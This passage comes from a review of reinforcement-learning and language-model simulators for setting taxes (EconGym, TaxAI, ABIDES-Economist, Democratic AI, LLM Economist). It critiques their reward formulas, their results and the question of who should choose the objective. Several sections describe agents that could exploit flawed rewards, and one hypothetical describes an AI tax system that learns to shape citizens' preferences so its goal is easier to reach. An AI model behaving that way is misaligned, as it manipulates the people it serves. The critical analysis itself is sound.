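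*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a simulator in which users build an economy from 11 types of households, firms, banks and public authorities. The fiscal authority sets spending and the taxes on income and wealth. The central bank sets a benchmark interest rate and the share of deposits that banks must hold in reserve. The pension authority sets the retirement age, the contribution rate and a growth target for the pension fund.

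| Authority | Reward in each year |
|---|---|
| Fiscal authority, growth | Y_t / Y_(t−1) − 1 |
| Fiscal authority, equality | 1 − Gini(income) |
| Fiscal authority, welfare | sum of household utilities |
| Central bank | exp(−[(π − π*)² + λ(g − g*)²]) |
| Pension authority | Y_t / Y_(t−1) − 1 |

Here π is inflation, g is growth, and π* and g* are their targets, for example 2% and 5%. The weight λ sets how much growth counts.

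These rewards can conflict. The central bank loses reward when growth exceeds 5%, while a fiscal authority that maximises growth is always rewarded for more. The paper also defines Y as nominal GDP, which rises with prices. If the program uses that definition, 10% inflation with unchanged production gives the fiscal authority a growth reward of 0.10, even though the central bank is supposed to prevent that inflation.

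The paper describes the pension authority's goal as sustainability, but its reward formula measures only GDP growth, not the fund's balance or the pensioners' income. In an experiment with 1,000 people and fixed retirement ages between 60 and 70, later retirement raised GDP and consumption but lowered welfare. The fund also lasted 15 years longer with retirement at 70 than at 60. A pension authority rewarded for GDP growth therefore has a reason to raise the retirement age, even if the fiscal authority is trying to maximise household utility.

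The central bank's reward barely responds to inflation if the program measures inflation as a fraction, as the formula does. Missing the target by ten percentage points gives exp(−0.01), or 99% of the maximum. Missing it by that much every year for 70 years would lower the total reward by about 0.7, less than the bank would gain from one extra year of the simulation.

### An equality reward that is never negative

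TaxAI's inequality reward is negative in almost every year, so an early collapse can raise the total reward by cutting the episode short. EconGym's equality reward, 1 minus the income Gini, is never negative, so each additional year adds to the total.

In one EconGym experiment, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called DDPG controlled all three authorities, and the economy lasted two years with a Gini coefficient of 0.00. The longest run in the paper's main comparison lasted 84 years with a Gini of 0.47. If the Gini coefficients refer to income, the undiscounted equality reward adds up to about 2 for the two-year run and about 45 for the 84-year run. TaxAI's reward would instead rank the two-year run higher, because its total would be about zero and the longer run's total would be negative.

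The positive reward creates a different problem, because a government could accept more inequality to keep the economy going. An economy with a Gini of 0.5 that lasts 80 years scores 40, while one with a Gini of 0.3 that lasts 50 years scores 35. The reward also doesn't depend on wealth or the level of income, so it doesn't prevent levelling down.

Mi and colleagues offer the three fiscal rewards as options but report no experiment that compares them. Their main comparison covers 33 combinations of authorities and methods. In 15 of these, the fiscal authority uses Saez's formula, and in seven it copies real tax policy. Only five have a fiscal authority that learns by reinforcement learning, and none of those economies lasts longer than 54 years. A natural first test would be to repeat these five with each of the three rewards, although the short runs suggest that the learning needs to improve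 before then.

### Do the authorities help or hinder each other?

To study cooperation and conflict, Mi and colleagues combined standard rules for the three authorities. The fiscal authority used Saez's tax formula. The central bank followed the Taylor rule, which sets interest rates according to inflation and output, and the pension authority followed a rule from the International Monetary Fund. The next table comes from their full list of results.

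| Active authorities | Years | GDP, billions | Welfare, millions | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | 68 | 23.4 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Central bank | 73 | 23.2 | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Fiscal and central bank | 54 | 19.4 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| Fiscal and pension | 75 | 22.5 | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| All three | 84 | 18.4 | 1.26 | 0.47 |

The paper's discussion, based on a set of graphs, does not match the table. According to the discussion, adding a central bank to the fiscal authority makes the economy last longer, but in the table that economy ends 14 years earlier. The discussion also ranks all three rules together as the worst combination, but in the table that economy lasts longest and ties for the highest welfare, though its GDP is the lowest. The graphs and the table may come from different runs. If so, chance can reverse the conclusion about which authorities work well together.

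Other entries in the full list are also reasons for caution. Three pairs of set-ups have identical results in every column, even though the set-ups in each pair use different authorities or methods. In two other set-ups, the same algorithm controls all three authorities, but one economy lasts 5 years and the other lasts 54. The paper gives no margins of error.

The 1,000 households in these experiments imitate behaviour from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances instead of learning to raise their own utility, so they can't learn to work less when a new tax makes work less worthwhile. This weakens any conclusion about equality and output, because in tax theory the two conflict mainly because of such responses.

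In economic theory, fiscal and monetary rules can clash when a central bank raises interest rates by more than inflation rises while the fiscal authority raises taxes too little to cover the interest on a growing debt. Standard analysis, which looks at small movements around a steady state, predicts that the economy will then move further and further from it. However, Rawat describes an experiment in which a trained agent reached a stable outcome under this combination and the three others that theory distinguishes. The suggested explanation is that the agent maximises utility over the whole range of possible outcomes, not just near one steady state. A conflict between two rules may therefore do less damage when people can learn to respond.

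### How capital flight limits redistribution

The Multi-Group Hierarchical Tax Game, the extension of TaxAI by Guo and colleagues, has several governments that compete for capital. Each one taxes its own 100 households by default. It also sets a capital tax τ, and capital moves according to

change in capital = −φ × (τ − average τ) × K

where K is the capital in that government's economy and φ sets how easily capital moves.

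Suppose two economies each start with 100 units of capital and φ is 1. One government taxes capital at 30% a year and the other at 10%. The first rate is 10 points above the average of 20%, so the first economy loses 10% of its capital every year. If nothing else adds to capital, 35 units remain after ten years. With TaxAI's production function and unchanged working hours, output and wages end up 30% lower than at the start.

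By then, the higher tax also raises very little extra revenue. A 30% tax on 35 units collects 10.5, while a 10% tax would have collected 10 if no capital had left. A government that wants to help poor households would have slightly more money to give them, but their wages would be much lower.

The best rate depends on how far ahead the government looks. Against a rival that stays at 10%, the rate that collects the most revenue in year n is 2.1/(n + 1), which is 19% for year 10, 10% for year 20 and 7% for year 30. A government planning for year 30 would therefore undercut its rival, and the rival would have a reason to cut its own rate in response. Economists call this a race to the bottom. If both governments set 30%, no capital moves and each collects 30, so an agreement between them could achieve far more redistribution than either could alone.

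The published game omits part of this trade-off. Its equation for government debt includes revenue from income, wealth and consumption taxes but not from the capital tax. In the game as printed, the capital tax therefore drives capital away without funding anything, so even a government that cares greatly about equality gains little from raising it.

### The same reward for every government

All governments in the game have the same reward, the log of output multiplied by equality. This reward only weakly discourages capital flight. At an output of 650,000, which is typical of the results, a government would accept a 30% loss of output to lower its Gini from 0.27 to 0.25. A government that maximised growth would try much harder to keep capital, but Guo and colleagues don't test one.

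The training method has three parts. Each government keeps its policy fixed for ten years at a time, so that it can observe how households respond. Under curriculum learning, φ starts near zero and rises during training, so that governments learn to manage their own economies before they compete. Updates are sequential, so only one group learns at a time. The table shows results for two groups when every agent learns with IPPO, averaged over 20 seeds.

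| Training | Years | Output, group 1 | Output, group 2 | Wealth Gini, group 1 | Wealth Gini, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 200 | 550,000 | 860,000 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Curriculum only | 194 | 560,000 | 880,000 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Sequential updates only | 215 | 570,000 | 770,000 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Both | 269 | 610,000 | 690,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

With both additions, the economies last 35% longer and the gap in output shrinks by 74%. The paper's abstract instead gives 60.92% and 44.12%, which don't follow from these figures. It also says that the learned policies benefit all groups, but group 2 produces 20% less than without the additions, and wealth inequality is slightly higher in both groups.

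The longer runs matter because the reward is positive every year. Leaving discounting aside, one extra year adds about 10 to a government's total reward, as much as lowering the Gini by 0.01 for more than 70 years. The governments therefore have a strong reason to keep the game going. The game ends for everyone if any group runs out of capital, or if any group's income Gini exceeds 0.469 after the first 20 years, so a government that attracts too much of its rival's capital can end its own rewards. Real governments face no such rule, so the game probably understates how hard they would compete.

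Group 2 has higher output and lower wealth inequality in all four rows, even though both governments have the same reward and algorithm. With three groups, the wealth Gini ranges from 0.09 to 0.27. The governments' goals are identical, so the order of training, the starting conditions or chance must explain the difference. An observer who saw only the outcomes could wrongly infer that one government gives equality much more weight than another.

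Moving from two groups to three also lowered average output per group by about 11%. Tax rates rose and differed more between governments, whereas a race to the bottom would have lowered them.

Another algorithm, HAA2C, produced an economy that lasted the full 300 years, with about three times the output and a wealth Gini of zero in both groups. This is the best result by the paper's own reward, but the discussion doesn't explain it. A second version with the same average actions lasted zero years, so the result seems more likely to come from an error in the program or the table than from an ideal tax policy.

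To find out how goals interact with competition, researchers could reward one government for growth and the other for equality, then swap the rewards. The swap is necessary because the two groups differ even when their goals are the same. Comparing the results at different values of φ would show how much equality each government gives up as capital becomes more mobile.

### Choosing whose welfare counts

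*ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator from J.P. Morgan in which households, firms, a central bank and a government can all learn. The government sets an income tax and decides what share of the tax credits each household receives, whereas the AI Economist shares revenue equally.

Its reward is a weighted sum of household utilities. A designer can weight all households equally (the utilitarian choice) or count only the household with the lowest savings (a version of the Rawlsian choice). Dwarakanath and colleagues instead give households less weight the more savings they have. Their settings produce the following weights.

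| Household's savings | Weight |
|---|---|
| −1 or less | 3.2 |
| −0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 or more | 0.001 |

The weights depend heavily on the unit used to measure savings. If it were one dollar, everyone with at least $1.20 would have the same tiny weight. The program presumably uses a much larger unit, since it rescales money for training.

These weights can reward the government for reducing a better-off household's savings, even if no one else gains. In this model, households gain utility directly from savings, in proportion to savings to the power of 0.67. If a household's savings stay at m, its contribution to the government's reward is proportional to (1.2 − m) × m^0.67, which is highest at m = 0.48. Above that level, the fall in the weight more than offsets the household's gain in utility, so the government's reward is higher if the household has less.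 Equal weights would avoid this.

In the experiment, two households and two firms interact for ten years. One household is twice as skilled as the other at one firm, and both are equally skilled at the second firm. After training, the government gave more tax credits to the less skilled household, which had lower savings. Dwarakanath and colleagues attribute this to that household's higher weight in the government's objective.

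Weighting the households equally might have led to the same pattern. The utility of savings rises more slowly as savings grow, so an extra dollar is worth about twice as much to a household with an eighth of the other's savings. Even a utilitarian government would have a reason to favour the poorer household. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to train one government with equal weights and another with all the weight on the worst-off household, and Dwarakanath and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

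The credits are also small, because the government pays back only 10% of the tax it collects. At a tax rate of 25%, they amount to 2.5% of wages. Households gain nothing from the other 90%, so taking a dollar from the richer household gives the poorer one at most ten cents. Raising the tax to help the poorer household makes sense only if the government values a dollar for that household at least ten times as much as a dollar for the richer one. A larger refund could change the best tax even if the weights stayed the same.

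### A reward that already contains the answer

An earlier study with a similar model, Dong, Dwarakanath and Vyetrenko (2023), *Analyzing the Impact of Tax Credits on Households in Simulated Economic Systems*, returns all tax revenue to three households. It measures each household's liquidity, which is its savings divided by its spending on consumption. The government's reward is

0.1 × (sum of household rewards) + sum of (credit / liquidity)

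A dollar of credit adds four times as much to the second term of the reward formula if it goes to a household with a liquidity of 0.5 instead of 2. The trained government did give more credit to the household with the lowest liquidity, but the formula directly rewards it for doing so. The result shows that the government learned to increase its reward, but gives little evidence that this policy is best for the households.

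The formula also fails for households without savings. All three households start with none, so the second term initially divides by zero. A household in debt has negative liquidity, so giving it a credit lowers the government's reward. Unless the program handles these cases separately, the government has an incentive not to help the households that may need it most.

The three households have the same skills but different tastes. The one with the lowest liquidity cares least about saving, so the government in effect pays people for saving less. Some people would object that this is unfair to a household that earned the same wage and saved more of it. Weighting households by skill would avoid this objection, but real governments can't observe skill directly.

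Dong and colleagues found that households' rewards were more equal with the learned credits than with fixed credits of $5,000 per household per quarter. However, the fixed payments don't depend on tax revenue, so the total amount paid may also have differed. A cleaner comparison would divide the same revenue equally among households.

### One goal, two training methods

Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024) returned to the economy with two households in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*. They kept the savings-based weights and compared two ways to train the agents. In independent learning, all agents update at the same time. PSRO instead trains each type of agent against a mixture of the other types' stored policies. After each round, it looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which no agent gains by switching to another stored policy.

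With PSRO, the government set lower tax rates than with independent learning but collected about the same revenue because households worked more. The less skilled household also worked and consumed more than the skilled one, whereas with independent learning the two worked and consumed similar amounts. The government had the same goal in both cases, so these differences came from the training method.

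The government trained by independent learning could have increased its reward by only 0.06% by switching to the PSRO policy. Two quite different taxes can earn nearly the same reward, so a learned tax rate is weak evidence of which objective produced it. This test covers only the policies that the two methods found, and a better one might exist.

The researchers evaluated each method in 500 test episodes, which average out random variation in testing but not in training. Training each method again with new seeds would show whether PSRO reliably leads to lower taxes. The model also has only two households, so it has no middle class, and one household's choices strongly affect wages, prices and tax revenue. Dwarakanath and colleagues recommend the simulator for exploring economic scenarios qualitatively, not for forecasting.

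## Who should choose the objective: formulas, votes and officials

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the government's goal. Households voted in Dizaji's studies, but only on how to spend the tax money. If real governments ever used such systems, designers could write and publish a formula for the goal, a program could learn the goal from people's votes, or elected officials could keep that choice for themselves.

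### Publishing the formula

Zheng and colleagues leave the choice of objective to whoever designs the simulation. Their method works with any objective that a program can compute, including ones too complicated for the mathematics of tax theory. People who disagree about values can share one simulation. One group could train a government to maximise equality times productivity, another could train one to help the poorest household, and they could compare the results. Zheng and colleagues hope that open code will make policymaking more democratic, because outsiders can inspect a proposal and build their own.

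However, people can read a formula without being able to predict its effects. In the earlier flat-tax example, setting EconoJax's equality weight to 0.5 would produce no tax at all. According to *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this kind of research, tax rates in the original AI Economist study exceeded 50% at all income levels and reached 80% on lower incomes, which voters would be unlikely to accept. Few people would guess such rates from the words "equality times productivity". Designers would need to publish the resulting taxes, and what each group gains or loses, along with the formula.

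Openness also doesn't change who writes the formula. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to learn the objective from people's votes because, they argue, AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the population.

### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues' experiment is an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal amount, between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it out according to a rule. If it pays equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 back, although the group gains 0.6. Players can therefore do better by keeping their coins and taking a share of what the others contribute. In the experiments,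 contributions fell from round to round with equal shares.

The researchers compared three standard rules. In the table, the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and the three poorer players contribute all their coins. Each cell shows the richer player's payout, then the payout to each poorer player.

| Rule | Payout depends on | Richer player contributes 10 | Richer player contributes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
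| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, as all shares are equal | 6.4 and 6.4 | 4.4 and 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 16 and 3.2 | 8 and 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 6.4 and 6.4 | 2.5 and 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule holds people responsible for their choices but not for their starting position. Its weakness is that the richer player loses coins by contributing. In this example, a richer player who contributes everything ends the round with 6.4 coins, while one who contributes nothing keeps 10. In the experiments, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but richer players did not, which left less to share.

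To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate the play of earlier participants. Pilot tests had shown that people's votes depended mainly on their relative payout, which is the payout divided by the coins they started with. A simulated player therefore voted for rule A over rule B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

where R is the player's total relative payout under each rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a redistribution rule that won as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival they had found.

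Finally, new human players tried two rules for ten rounds each and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57% |
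| Human referees | 62% |

The referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The learned rule's closest contest was with the liberal egalitarian rule. When the players had 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the learned rule got 47% of the votes, which is not reliably different from a tie.

The learned rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so it moved money from richer to poorer players. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It combined high output with low inequality better than the rival rules did, although the reward it was trained on included neither.

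The rule trained on simulated rational players was harsher on the richer player. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mainly the poorer three, who had three quarters of the votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. In this game, the ability to withhold money protected the rich minority better than its single vote did. A minority that can't withhold anything the majority needs would not have this protection.

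Learning from votes also involves formulas. Suppose a player is undecided between two rules. One extra coin over the whole game raises the chance of a vote from 50% to 67% if the player receives 2 coins a round, but only to 53% if the player receives 10. The program is therefore rewarded for favouring the poor, much as it would be under inverse-income-weighted welfare, except that Koster and colleagues estimated this preference from behaviour.

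Under the same formula, the program gains little by helping a player who is unlikely to vote for its rule. If a player with 2 coins a round would get 6 fewer coins over the game under the program's rule than under the rival rule, one extra coin raises the chance of winning that player's vote only from about 1.5% to 3%. A welfare function that counts everyone's utility would not neglect people because their votes are hard to win.

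Researchers still decide who takes part, what people vote on and how to count the votes. Koster and colleagues recruited participants online in the UK and the US and counted every vote equally. In a later version, HCMD-zero, Tacchetti and colleagues started from a random rule and repeatedly improved it with new human votes, so they didn't have to pick a rival rule for training. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

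However, they warn that participants who know their behaviour will train the system may act strategically to influence it. They also call training on votes a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

### Language models that elect a tax-setter

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds elections to a simulated tax system. The language model Llama-3.1-8B plays a hundred workers and the government agent that taxes them. Each worker has a short biography and a skill level drawn from US income data. One is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, and another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. Workers choose their weekly hours, and the program shares the tax revenue equally. The program adds past taxes and their results to the model's instructions and prompts it for a better choice.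 The model's network doesn't change during the simulation.

The government's objective is

welfare = u₁/z₁ + … + u_N/z_N

where u is a worker's utility and z is income before tax. This resembles the AI Economist's weighted welfare, but the weights don't add up to 1, so a poorer economy can score higher. Suppose utility is proportional to the square root of income, leaving effort aside. If everyone's income falls to a quarter, utility halves, but every weight quadruples, so measured welfare doubles. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the published run, which suggests that the government didn't exploit this flaw.

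In one version, workers also lose utility when a language model rates the tax as a poor fit for their biography. The government then has a reason to satisfy opinions generated by the model, so the biographies become part of the objective.

Without elections, the learned tax in this version scored 93% higher than the US schedule, while a schedule based on Saez's approach scored 114% higher. Saez's formula also scored higher than the learned tax in a simpler version with three tax brackets and no opinions. The paper's abstract nonetheless states that the learned taxes improve welfare relative to Saez's. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the language model, because the researchers found the Saez schedules by starting from the model's solution and improving it.

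In simulations with elections, workers vote at the end of each year to keep the tax-setter or replace it with a challenger. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly put each other in office, and the third had about 25% less utility. In a run with a hundred workers, the leader changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when the winner set a good tax and drifted when the tax was poor.

Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax, but they show this only in a graph and don't give average welfare with and without voting. In another test, welfare fell from 85% to 63% of the best possible level when they removed the instruction to stick with the best tax found so far. Frequent changes of leader could also lower welfare if new leaders abandon good taxes.

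### What a majority can ignore

The three-worker run illustrates a general problem with majority rule, which a small calculation makes clearer. Suppose a population has three equally large groups that earn 20, 40 and 120 without tax. They vote on a flat tax that the government pays back in equal shares, and the elasticity of income is 0.25. A household's preferred tax then follows from the earlier flat-tax formula, with all the weight on that household:

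t = (1 − m) / (1 − m + 0.25)

where m is the household's income divided by the average income, which is 60. The poorest group prefers a tax of 73%, the middle group 57% and the richest group no tax. The middle group's choice beats any other proposal, because either the poorest or the richest group always sides with it. Majority voting thus produces the same tax as an objective that gives all the weight to the middle group.

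Now suppose the middle group earns 60 and the richest 100. The average is still 60, but the middle group no longer gains from redistribution, so the winning tax falls from 57% to zero. The poorest group's income and preference haven't changed. A majority can therefore disregard the poor as well as the rich. Legal protections for minorities are the usual remedy, and Koster and colleagues suggest adding something similar to the program's objective. Someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, so this part of the objective would not come from the vote.

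### Votes cast by simulated people

Koster and colleagues trained their rule with simulated voters but tested its popularity with real people. The LLM Economist has no such check, so its elections are informative about real politics only if language models vote as people do.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested this with survey data from three US presidential elections. They asked two models, including the same Llama model, how each respondent had voted, given the person's age, education, ideology and other details. The models got about 85% of the votes right, but their predicted vote shares for some demographic groups were off by 10 percentage points or more. Asking several times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because the models kept making the same mistakes. Telling the models to be fair could double the error for a group.

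Models also exaggerate how much people's opinions depend on the groups they belong to. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among US survey respondents, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Larger models were no better. In a simulated tax election, entrepreneurs might therefore vote almost as a bloc against a tax and teachers for it, even if real entrepreneurs and teachers are divided. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the models have political preferences of their own.

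Simulated elections and parliaments have similar problems. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated elections in seven countries, and the best of the four language models tested identified the largest party in only two. When simulated legislators' party line conflicted with their district's interests, they sided with the district 6% of the time with one model and 54% with another. If such legislators voted on taxes, whoever picked the language model would influence which taxes passed, even without writing an objective.

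### Keeping the choice political

Some critics object to handing the choice to an optimiser even if it works perfectly. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality. An AI system tries out taxes on the population, observes how people react and keeps adjusting the rates. They think such a system is possible but see three dangers.

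One problem is that a reinforcement-learning system gives no weight to anything outside its goal and constraints, so a government rewarded only for equality would not take individual freedom into account. Designers could add freedom to the formula, but they would have to decide how much freedom a given fall in the Gini coefficient is worth. Many people would deny that any such exchange rate exists.

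Another danger is that the system changes what paying tax means. Citizens may see taxes as a contribution they owe each other, while the system treats people as sources of revenue whose behaviour it can steer.

The last danger is that the system could influence what people want. It would learn which policies change taxpayers' attitudes and could use those policies to make its goal easier to reach. People are supposed to choose the ends and use science only to find the means, but this system would also shape the ends. This effect could not appear in the AI Economist or TaxAI, because their households' utility formulas never change.

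These objections apply less to research like that of Zheng and colleagues, as long as the learning stays inside a simulation and people decide whether to adopt the resulting tax policy. In that case, nobody experiments on citizens or adjusts their taxes automatically. The problem of competing values remains, because the proposed tax still reflects only what the formula includes.

One could reply that existing tax codes also have objectives, though governments state them less openly. Mökander and Schroeder note that the US uses tax exemptions to pursue social policy and that lawmakers grant some of them to please supporters. Saez's method can recover the welfare weights that would justify an existing tax schedule. Mökander and Schroeder accept much of this. They think optimisation is useful mainly because it forces a government to state its aims, so that the public can debate them.

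The reply shows that rejecting optimisation doesn't keep hidden objectives out of taxation. But its promise of openness holds only if designers publish everything that matters, and Mi and colleagues' paper omits the weights in TaxAI's mixed reward. Ordinary politics also has an advantage that the reply overlooks, because legislators can agree on a tax without agreeing on its purpose. In the earlier two-household example, the best tax is 17% if the equality score is raised to a power of 1 and 58% if it is raised to a power of 3. Two parties that hold these views could settle on 40% while each keeps its own view of fairness. If they had to write a joint formula, they would have to settle that disagreement first. An automatic system would then change the tax whenever people's behaviour changed, perhaps to a rate neither party would have accepted.

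Leaving the choice of objective to politics has its own weaknesses. Officials depend on majorities, which can ignore minorities, and on supporters who want exemptions. A legislature may also never state what a tax is for, which makes it hard to judge whether the tax works.

Koster and colleagues want to combine the approaches. They reject "AI government" and see their method as a way to develop policies, with elected representatives deciding whether to implement them. A legislature could, for example, ask for taxes trained under several objectives and compare how they would affect poor, middle-income and rich households. It could choose one, change it or reject them all. The people who select the objectives and build the simulation would still have considerable influence, because the legislature would be shown only the taxes that had been trained.
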